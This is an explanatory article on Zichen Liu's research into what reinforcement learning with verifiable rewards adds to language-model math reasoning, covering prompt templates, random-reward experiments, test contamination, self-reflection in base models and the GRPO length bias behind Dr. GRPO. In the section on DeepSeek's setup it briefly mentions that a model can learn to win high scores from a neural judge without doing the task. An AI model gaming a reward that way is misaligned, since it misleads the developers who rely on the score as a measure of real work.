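# Zichen Liu on what reinforcement learning adds to language-model reasoning

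## The training method in question and what Liu claims about it

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a math problem, it may solve the problem, or it may write four more in the same style, as many worksheets do. To get a model that reliably answers, developers have usually added supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions with good answers.

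In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had left that stage out. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and the model's score on a hard high-school math contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model's answers got longer and it rechecked its work more often. Many people concluded that reinforcement learning had produced reasoning abilities that the base model lacked.

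Zichen Liu, a research engineer at Sea AI Lab who is also affiliated with the National University of Singapore, was among the first to check what base models could already do before reinforcement learning, and whether the training formula itself might be making answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined these questions in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025) and then in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

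### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

The method goes by the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. It needs questions whose final answers a program can check, which in practice mostly means math and code. One round runs like this:

- The current model writes several answers to the same question. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
- A program compares each final answer with the known correct one and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning in between doesn't count.
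- Each answer then gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it scored than the average answer to that question. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right answer sits 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below.
- An update to the model's parameters makes the answers with positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

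Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximizing

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r]\right]$$

This is the average reward $r$ that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns on the answers $y$ it samples for questions $x$ from the training set $D$. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers within a group, as in the example above, then rescales the result by the spread of the rewards and by the length of the answer.

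The model learns only from its own attempts. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that if a base model never samples a right answer, reinforcement learning has no reward signal and can't improve it. The base model therefore has to start out fairly good. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, researchers had explored the main ideas behind RLVR well before DeepSeek, but several sources suggest that such training only became viable with base models from about 2024 on.

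The loop also rewards the answer as a whole, so every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped produce the answer. A habit of phrasing can therefore spread just because it tends to appear in right answers.

### Templates, tests and pass rates

A base model continues text, so the wording around a question matters a great deal. A *template* is the fixed wording that researchers wrap around each question. DeepSeek's template introduces a conversation in which an assistant thinks the problem through and then answers, with tags marking the two parts. DeepSeek deliberately left out advice about rechecking or problem-solving strategy so that it could observe what the training brought out. Liu and colleagues compare this "R1 template" with the Qwen-Math template, a chat layout with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and with using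 the question alone.

A template can raise or lower a base model's score. The measured gain from training is the score after training minus the score before, so it depends partly on which template the base model got.

Three tests come up again and again in this debate:

- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions from 2021 with five levels of difficulty.
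- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest for high-school students. Its answers are numbers, so checking them is easy. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, and on a single attempt at each, one lucky answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.
- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, is the easier round from which students qualify for AIME.

All of these problems are public. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions from its training data, but admits in the later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its filter can't catch paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may have leaked into the data.

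Researchers usually report *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. DeepSeek reduces the noise in this figure by averaging over many sampled answers per question (64 for AIME). *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem once in 20 tries on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%, but it has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 independent tries. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a user who wants one answer, while pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. In math, pass@k also counts lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can still end in the right number.

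### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek-R1, the polished one, was trained on thousands of worked examples before reinforcement learning. The dispute concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no such examples. *R1-Zero-like training* has since come to mean applying RLVR directly to a base model.

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and, separately, the use of the required tags. It did not use a second neural network as the judge, because in long training runs a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question.

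On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 samples, the score was 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's o1-0912 using the same voting method. The revision reports a final pass@1 of 77.9%, and people now cite both this figure and 71.0%. In the revision's breakdown of MATH by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90% or more early and stayed there.

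As the scores rose, answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek described this as the model learning to use more "thinking time". *Self-reflection*, text in which a model rechecks or revises its own reasoning, also became more common. DeepSeek had three people list reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

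The example that made the report famous comes from an intermediate version of the model. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then stopped and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started over from the original equation. DeepSeek called this the "aha moment" and presented it as evidence that, with the right incentives, a model develops problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

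DeepSeek goes too far in attributing the growth in length "solely" to the model's own adaptation rather than outside changes. At step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both performance and length jumped at that point. The surge in "wait" came at around the same time. The higher limit doesn't explain the earlier growth, however.

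### Liu's two claims

Within days, several groups imitated the training on small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, most of them from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and reported aha moments too. Liu had by then worked on reinforcement learning for several years, first on game-playing agents and later on training language models. The blog post came out on February 7, 2025, with six authors. The paper followed on March 21 with eight authors and names Liu as project lead. Liu and colleagues published it at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year and revised it in October. "Liu's claims" therefore refers to views that Liu shares with the co-authors.

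Liu and colleagues say one should be "more conservative in claiming the huge gains brought about by pure RL". If the template, the wording researchers wrap around a question, doesn't suit the base model, the model scores lower than it could. Reinforcement learning then recovers the lost performance, and comparing scores before and after training makes the recovery look like progress. Where the template does suit the model, Liu and colleagues think that training on even a small set of easy questions can work, by "reinforcing correct reasoning behaviors instead of infusing new knowledge". This is usually called *elicitation*, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

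The claim about "pure RL" may apply less broadly than its wording suggests. It is based on an experiment on one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its makers had specialized for math during pretraining. The experiment supports a warning about gains measured on that model much better than it supports a warning about reinforcement learning in general.

Liu and co-authors write that the growth in answer length "may also be attributed to a bias" in GRPO. Its formula divides by the length of the answer, so a long wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, and training can favor rambling when the model is wrong. The word "also" allows for other causes, including the one DeepSeek had in mind. In the abstract, they write more bluntly that GRPO "artificially increases response length", especially for wrong answers.

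Both claims are compatible with reinforcement learning improving reasoning, although the title of the blog post can suggest that it does nothing. In the post, Liu and colleagues dispute when self-reflection first appears. They found it in base models before any reinforcement learning, though much of it was useless, and they say reinforcement learning improves reasoning by making it useful. In the paper, they compare DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model and report "substantial performance gains from R1-Zero training". They also trained models with a corrected version of GRPO and advertised the results, which suggests that they consider the training worthwhile.

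### Three questions that people run together

The question "Does reinforcement learning teach models to reason?" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence about one to settle another.

A researcher can test how much of a score gain comes from elicitation by looking for simpler ways to get the same improvement from the base model, such as a better template, or by training with rewards that carry little or no information about whether the answer is right. Qwen2.5-Math improves even when the rewards are random, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes the reason as an open question. A gain that is mostly elicitation can still be worth having, because a model that solves a problem every time is more useful than one that solves it only under the right prompt.

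Longer and self-correcting answers could be a sign of a new reasoning skill. They could also come from a pretraining habit that the reward made more frequent or, in the case of length, be a side effect of the training formula. The scores aren't enough to tell which, because accuracy can rise for one reason while length rises for another.

Liu's two studies hardly address whether a model can solve problems after reinforcement learning that its base model could not. Pass@1 can't measure this, because it also rises when a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues test the question directly by giving base models and trained models hundreds of tries at each problem. Liu's studies use pass@8, but only to check that base models sometimes succeed and so give the training something to reward. Their point about the missing reward signal applies only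 to a model that fails on every problem it trains on, so it doesn't show that the base model's limits are final. A model that practices on problems it can sometimes solve might still get better at ones it never could, and finding out whether it does would take experiments.

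## How much of the score gain was already in the base model

### Dropping the template

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math (university-level problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). The model averaged 26.5% with the Qwen-Math template, 0.0% with the R1 template and 38.2% with the question alone. (They print 0.2% for AIME without a template, but the 38.2% average requires 20.0%.) It averaged 23.8% with four solved examples in the prompt, the traditional way to test a base model.

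They guess that the cause is Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, in which Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. If those pairs appeared as plain text, with the answer straight after the question, then a bare question resembles the training data more than a templated one does. This fits their finding that the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every bare question, while the Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template than without it. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, later saw a related effect while training the larger Qwen2.5-32B, whose reasoning was more stable when the prompts matched the format of its earlier training.

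DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate of any model tested without a template. DeepSeek's template therefore suited its own base model much better than Qwen2.5-Math, and the Qwen figures are no reason to discount the gain DeepSeek reported on AIME.

### Splitting the gain

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen-Math template, using Dr. GRPO, their corrected version of GRPO. The average rose to 51.4%. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the total gain available from dropping the template instead of training.

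| Test | Qwen-Math template | Question alone | After training | Share of gain from dropping the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 12% |
| AMC | 38.6 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 50.6 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 63% |
| Minerva Math | 9.9 | 21.3 | 30.1 | 56% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.6 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 74% |
| Average | 26.5 | 38.2 | 51.4 | 47% |

Training raises the score by 24.9 points over the base model with the Qwen-Math template but by only 13.2 points over the base model with the best prompt, so the better prompt accounts for about 47% of the apparent gain. The split is nearly the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which scores 24.2% with the template, 33.1% without it and 42.1% after training, so removing the template accounts for half the gain. A researcher who used the R1 template as the baseline for the 7B model could have reported a gain of 51.4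 points.

This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning and prompting work the same way. Two models can have the same average score but solve different problems. The trained model was also tested with the template, so it had learned to do well despite it, and it may do so in a different way from how the base model does well without it. The remaining 13.2 points aren't necessarily a new ability either, since there might be a better prompt than the bare question. The 47% measures only how much of the headline gain disappears under a fairer baseline.

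The AIME row is the least reliable, because its score of 43.3% is 13 problems out of 30, with one attempt at each. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested the trained model with ten runs and got 28.0%, against 20.7% for the base model. They came much closer to reproducing the overall gain. Their average across the five tests rose from 37.5% before training to 50.4% after, a gain of 12.9 points compared with Liu's 13.2. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than Qwen2.5, the trained model scored 8.8% and the base model 8.7%.

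### Easy questions and a weaker model

To see what the training questions contribute, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompt formats on four question sets. The sets contained 57,000 varied questions, 12,000 competition questions from MATH, 8,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and 2,000 basic arithmetic questions. Every prompt format ended at about 40% accuracy when paired with a suitable question set. Accuracy leveled off lower when the R1 template was used with the narrow sets. With the Qwen-Math template, training on the grade-school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the five much harder tests.

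Grade-school problems contain no competition math, so the model can't have learned the techniques it needed from the questions. This is the best evidence in the paper for the idea that training reinforces good habits and adds no knowledge. The doubling is measured from the template score of 24.2%, though, and a run that ends at 40% gains about seven points over the bare-question score of 33.1%. The R1 results fit the idea less well, because the model did need broad practice there. Liu and colleagues accept that when the template is badly mismatched, the improvement comes mainly from reinforcement learning.

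They also tried Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at math. Reinforcement learning raised its average score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. The same training raised a version with extra pretraining on mathematical text from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version was further pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, as they suspected Qwen had been. Its score rose from 0.14% to 20.7%, above the 17.1% scored by Meta's own instruction-tuned model.

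What the model learned in pretraining determined how much reinforcement learning could improve it, and its score before that training didn't predict the limit. The 0.14% probably has the same cause as the 0.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since this Llama had also learned from bare questions and was then tested with the R1 template. Without its score on bare questions, we can't tell how much of the 20.6-point gain is recovery of ability it already had.

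The Llama runs are also compatible with the opposite view. Extra pretraining makes right answers common enough for the reward to reinforce, and reinforcement learning might then add something new to what the model can do. Distinguishing the two views requires an experiment in which the reward gives the model no information about math.

### Rewards with no information in them

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran that experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for handing out rewards. From a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, the gains were:

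- 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers
- 27.1 points when they rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries
- 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers matching a label they knew to be wrong
- 21.4 points when every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it said
- 13.8 points when they rewarded any answer that contained a box, as the template asks

The wrong labels were answers that the model itself often gave, and Shao and colleagues suspect that many were close to correct and came from mostly sound reasoning, so rewarding them is less strange than it sounds. The random reward did not favor sound reasoning, yet it still produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

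Llama and OLMo2, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved under every reward that wasn't random. Many papers in early 2025 had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that two of those methods, including one that trains on a single example, often did nothing for other model families. They cite Liu's paper as one source of the hypothesis that RLVR brings out abilities the base model already has, at least at the scale open-source groups can afford.

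Liu's template result makes the random-reward gain less surprising. Removing the template raises the same model's MATH-500 score by 18.4 points without any training, and the two studies have similar baselines (50.6% and 49.4%). Spurious Rewards also reports that using meaningless LaTeX placeholder text as the prompt adds 19.4 points over the default prompt. Random rewards, removing the template, and the placeholder prompt each bring the model to roughly 70%, though none of them provides information about which answers are right. Training with correct rewards brings it to 78.5%.

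The extra gain from correct rewards matters more on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards still did clearly better, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Code that never runs

The random rewards brought out what Shao and colleagues call *code reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then predicts its output without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained code reasoning, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The first version of the paper also gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6%.

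If code is the better strategy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using it more often should raise the score by itself. Shao and colleagues tested this by forcing every answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score by 15.0 points but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6, because Llama has no such habit of using code. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but scored lower with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Nearly all of that model's gain from training came from problems on which it stopped using code.

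Code reasoning can't explain the whole gain. If the share of answers using code rose from 65% to 95.6%, and the accuracy of answers with and without code stayed the same, the score would rise by only about 10 points, half of what random rewards achieved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped working, but the wrong-label reward did as well as before on MATH-500. They mention less repetition as another habit that training may strengthen. With correct rewards, however, code use first rose and then fell back as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which they take as a sign of real learning.

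### How a coin flip could have a direction

In theory, random rewards should have no net effect. If a coin flip decides the reward, the advantage is positive as often as negative for every kind of answer, so the updates cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues looked for the missing direction in *clipping*, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the answer:

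$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Once $r_t$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, passes $1+\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops raising that token's probability. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token that started at 0.05 reaches the limit at 0.06. A token that started at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never stops its rise. Because the limit blocks some increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, many random updates should move the model toward what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code.

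Shao and colleagues found that random rewards gave no reliable improvement once they switched clipping off, though scores in individual runs could rise or fall by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but by the February 2026 revision they gave clipping as the explanation in the abstract.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found support for part of this. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start. Two other algorithms, which follow the true gradient of the expected reward, left the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B flat under random rewards, as expected in theory. But GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, so it is hard to say that it elicits ability the base model already had.

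### Four explanations for the Qwen result

**Understated baselines.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had tested the starting model badly. Shao and colleagues report a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% for the same model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Chandak and colleagues' post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better test might raise the trained model's score just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest both models, but said that to their knowledge the trained ones weren't available.

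Liu's figures are a partial answer to the objection, since the untrained model could already reach 69.0%. Against that baseline, the random-reward model's 70.8% is a gain of 1.8 points, and the correct-reward model's 78.5% is a gain of 9.5. The comparison mixes two test set-ups, so the decimals mean little, but I would still attribute most of the random-reward model's reported 21.4-point gain to the prompt.

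**Test questions in the pretraining data.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and got 53.6% of the answers right without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

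It is hard to explain this unless MATH-500 was in the pretraining data. That is a problem for both Shao's result and Liu's, because some of the base model's 69.0% may come from memorization. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the effect of random rewards. I think they go too far in ruling out mathematical strength, because long sums with messy decimals differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and a habit that helps on one may not help on the other.

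In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) copied internal activity from a model trained on spurious rewards into the base model, one layer at a time, and traced the recall of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by turning particular neurons in those layers up or down. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and correct afterward, which assumes much of what they set out to show. On LiveMathBench, they found small gains on the same questions, whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think those gains come from better formatting and latent ability, which is close to Liu's account.

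**Clipping.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reran the random-reward training with several seeds and got the reverse of Shao's result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This size comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a small bias from clipping would add up over hundreds of steps. The reruns are better evidence, but results vary so much between seeds that neither group's runs settle whether clipping raises accuracy.

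**The strength of the starting model.** Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already mostly right. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct. Random rewards then cost the correct answers, on average, this much of the advantage they deserved:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The loss is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models are damaged less. But the same formula gives the advantage those answers should have received, so on average the loss cancels that advantage completely, however strong the model. The argument therefore explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their scores go up.

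Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. So the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Contamination may still contribute to it, since Chen and colleagues write that this Llama's base and teacher models both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

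### Random rewards on problems nobody had seen

*Checking the Checkers* points out that these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, which is one reason they are hard to reconcile. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided some of this problem by following a single model, OLMo-2-7B, through saved copies from its pretraining and testing it on newly generated word problems that couldn't have leaked into its training data.

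Early copies of the model learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. By the end of the main pretraining phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Shortly afterward, once the developers had switched to a richer mix of data with more task-focused text, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points. That gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve copies from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 for only three.

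Contamination can't explain those gains. Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later copy on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later one gained more (13.7 points against 2.9 when the later copy had written the answers). Since both copies learned from the same number of right and wrong answers, Chen's count of correct answers can't account for the difference. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. Some runs still climbed from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%.

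This is good evidence for elicitation, from a model outside the Qwen family. A coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so whatever produced the 68.5% was in the model or the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it might be something shallow, such as a more reliable way of writing out answers. The runs are also so erratic that their best results show what training can bring out rather than what it usually does.

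The same experiments count against the stronger half of Liu's claim, that training adds no knowledge. Correct rewards worked far better than random ones on the new word problems, as they did on Wu's arithmetic. The model therefore gained something from the information in the reward, though that may have been skill at using what it already knew.

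## Whether self-reflection and longer answers show new reasoning

DeepSeek took R1-Zero's more frequent rechecking and longer answers as signs that the model was learning to reason. Liu and co-authors examined the rechecking in the February 2025 blog post, and in the March paper they traced part of the growth in length to GRPO's formula.

### Rechecking before any reinforcement learning

For the blog post, Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over the five difficulty levels. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures (which set how random the sampling is), giving 40,000 answers per model. The researchers then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again".

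The Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math models all wrote self-reflection phrases without any reinforcement learning, and did so more often at higher temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B wrote none. Most small-scale imitations of R1-Zero had started from the Qwen2.5 models, which reflected the most. One of these imitations, SimpleRL-Zero, had published an example question to illustrate its results. When Liu and colleagues gave that question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, the model already corrected itself.

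None of these was the base model that DeepSeek had trained to make R1-Zero. In March, Liu and colleagues ran that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions with the R1 template and found that it reflects too. In one answer, it interrupts a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So this way of talking existed before reinforcement learning, which made it more common in R1-Zero.

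Liu and colleagues found that much of the rechecking in base models was useless, and they call it *superficial self-reflection*. Some of the reflections they read in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers confirmed a right answer or fixed a wrong one. Others introduced errors, as when one answer reached the correct x = 12 and then added an incorrect x = 4 while rechecking. Some repeated themselves and never produced an answer.

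They also report that most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model gets only 33.0% of MATH-500 right with the same template. When about two thirds of its answers are wrong, most reflective phrases would appear in wrong answers even if reflection made no difference to accuracy.

### Problems with counting phrases

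Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their count because it often appears without any real rechecking, so their count can't show how common the word was in the base model. DeepSeek included "wait" in its count, so the two groups measured different things.

For the March paper, they cut the list to 15 phrases, dropping "try again" as well. Even these phrases can mislead, since one answer uses "check again" only to describe an ordinary search through values of k. So they also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each answer showed self-reflection, even if it contained none of the phrases. GPT-4o-mini made mistakes too, such as counting an answer that tried 496, rejected it because it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492.

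They combined the two methods so that each would filter out the other's false positives. That makes the positive cases more believable, but if an answer has to pass both tests, the count misses any rechecking that doesn't use a listed phrase. They had added the judge partly to catch those cases.

The combined count marks a question as showing reflection if at least one of eight answers does. A model that reflected in one answer in 20 would therefore be counted as reflecting on about a third of the questions. The results are good evidence that base models can recheck themselves, but not that they often do. The exception for Llama is also doubtful, because with the March list, Llama models frequently wrote "think again".

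### Why answers shrank and then grew

Several groups had seen answers get shorter early in training and then suddenly longer, and had taken the increase for the aha moment. Liu and colleagues reproduced the pattern by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target number. The reward was 0 for an answer the program couldn't parse, 0.1 for a parsable but wrong answer, and 1 for a correct one.

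Until step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 reward by stopping before the token limit and putting its answer inside the required tags. Long, rambling wrong answers became rarer, so the average length dropped. After step 88, the model began to earn the full reward more often by trying more combinations of numbers. Right answers got longer because they contained more attempts. Useless reflection also increased, which added to the surge in length.

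In this account, the base model was already retrying before training, so reinforcement learning did not suddenly produce the behavior. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves reasoning by turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. Reinforcement learning therefore makes a real contribution, since a model is much more useful when its rechecking catches errors.

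The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, however, because Liu and colleagues infer it from the rising reward and don't report how many reflections fixed an error before and after training. Countdown is also a favorable case because it practically requires trial and error. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH questions, response length again fell and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases did not fall and rise with it. That run was unfinished when they published.

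In February, Liu, Chen and colleagues attributed the growth in length to reinforcement learning "optimizing well-designed rule-based reward functions". On this account, the extra length in right answers served a purpose. In March they added a less favorable explanation, which could also apply to the Countdown run because that run used GRPO.

### The two divisions in GRPO

For each question, GRPO samples $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and maximizes

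$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|o_i|}\right]$$

$$S_i=\sum_{t}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\right)$$

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $S_i$ adds up a score for each of its tokens $t$. In that score, $r_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio kept between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which is the clipping discussed in the previous section. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by $|o_i|$ and by $\text{std}(R)$, the spread of the rewards.

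Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as much, including wherever the model continued when it could have stopped, so its wrong answers tend to get longer. The effect reverses for right answers. With an advantage of +1, each token of the short answer gets +0.01 and each token of the long one gets +0.001, so training favors shorter right answers.

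Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles the advantages. If only 1 is right, or all but 1, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the division roughly quadruples the advantages.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact weight for large groups. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, GRPO multiplies the value of a small improvement on it by

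$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This factor is 2 at a solve rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. "Overweight" here means relative to a model that maximizes its average accuracy. The division narrows the gap between evenly split questions and the rest, but evenly split questions still produce the largest updates under GRPO because they contain the most contrast between right and wrong answers.

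The extra weight isn't necessarily bad either. Bay and Yearick simulated training without a language model, representing each of 6,000 questions by a single adjustable probability of success. On the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average solve rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. Whether this carries over to real language models is an open question.

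### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues propose removing both divisions, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they replace the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. The justification is a standard derivation. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward is, up to a constant factor,

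$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(R_i-\text{mean}(R)\right)\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

where $q$ is the question. Neither the answer's length nor the spread of the rewards appears as a divisor.

The length division is also common outside GRPO. The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, doesn't include it, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where averaging over tokens is harmless because every text block has the same length. Two of the five implementations belonged to replications of R1-Zero, so the length bias could have contributed to the growth of answers in those projects even though they didn't use GRPO.

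To test the fix, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate. They saw a similar contrast on a Llama model with extra math pretraining.

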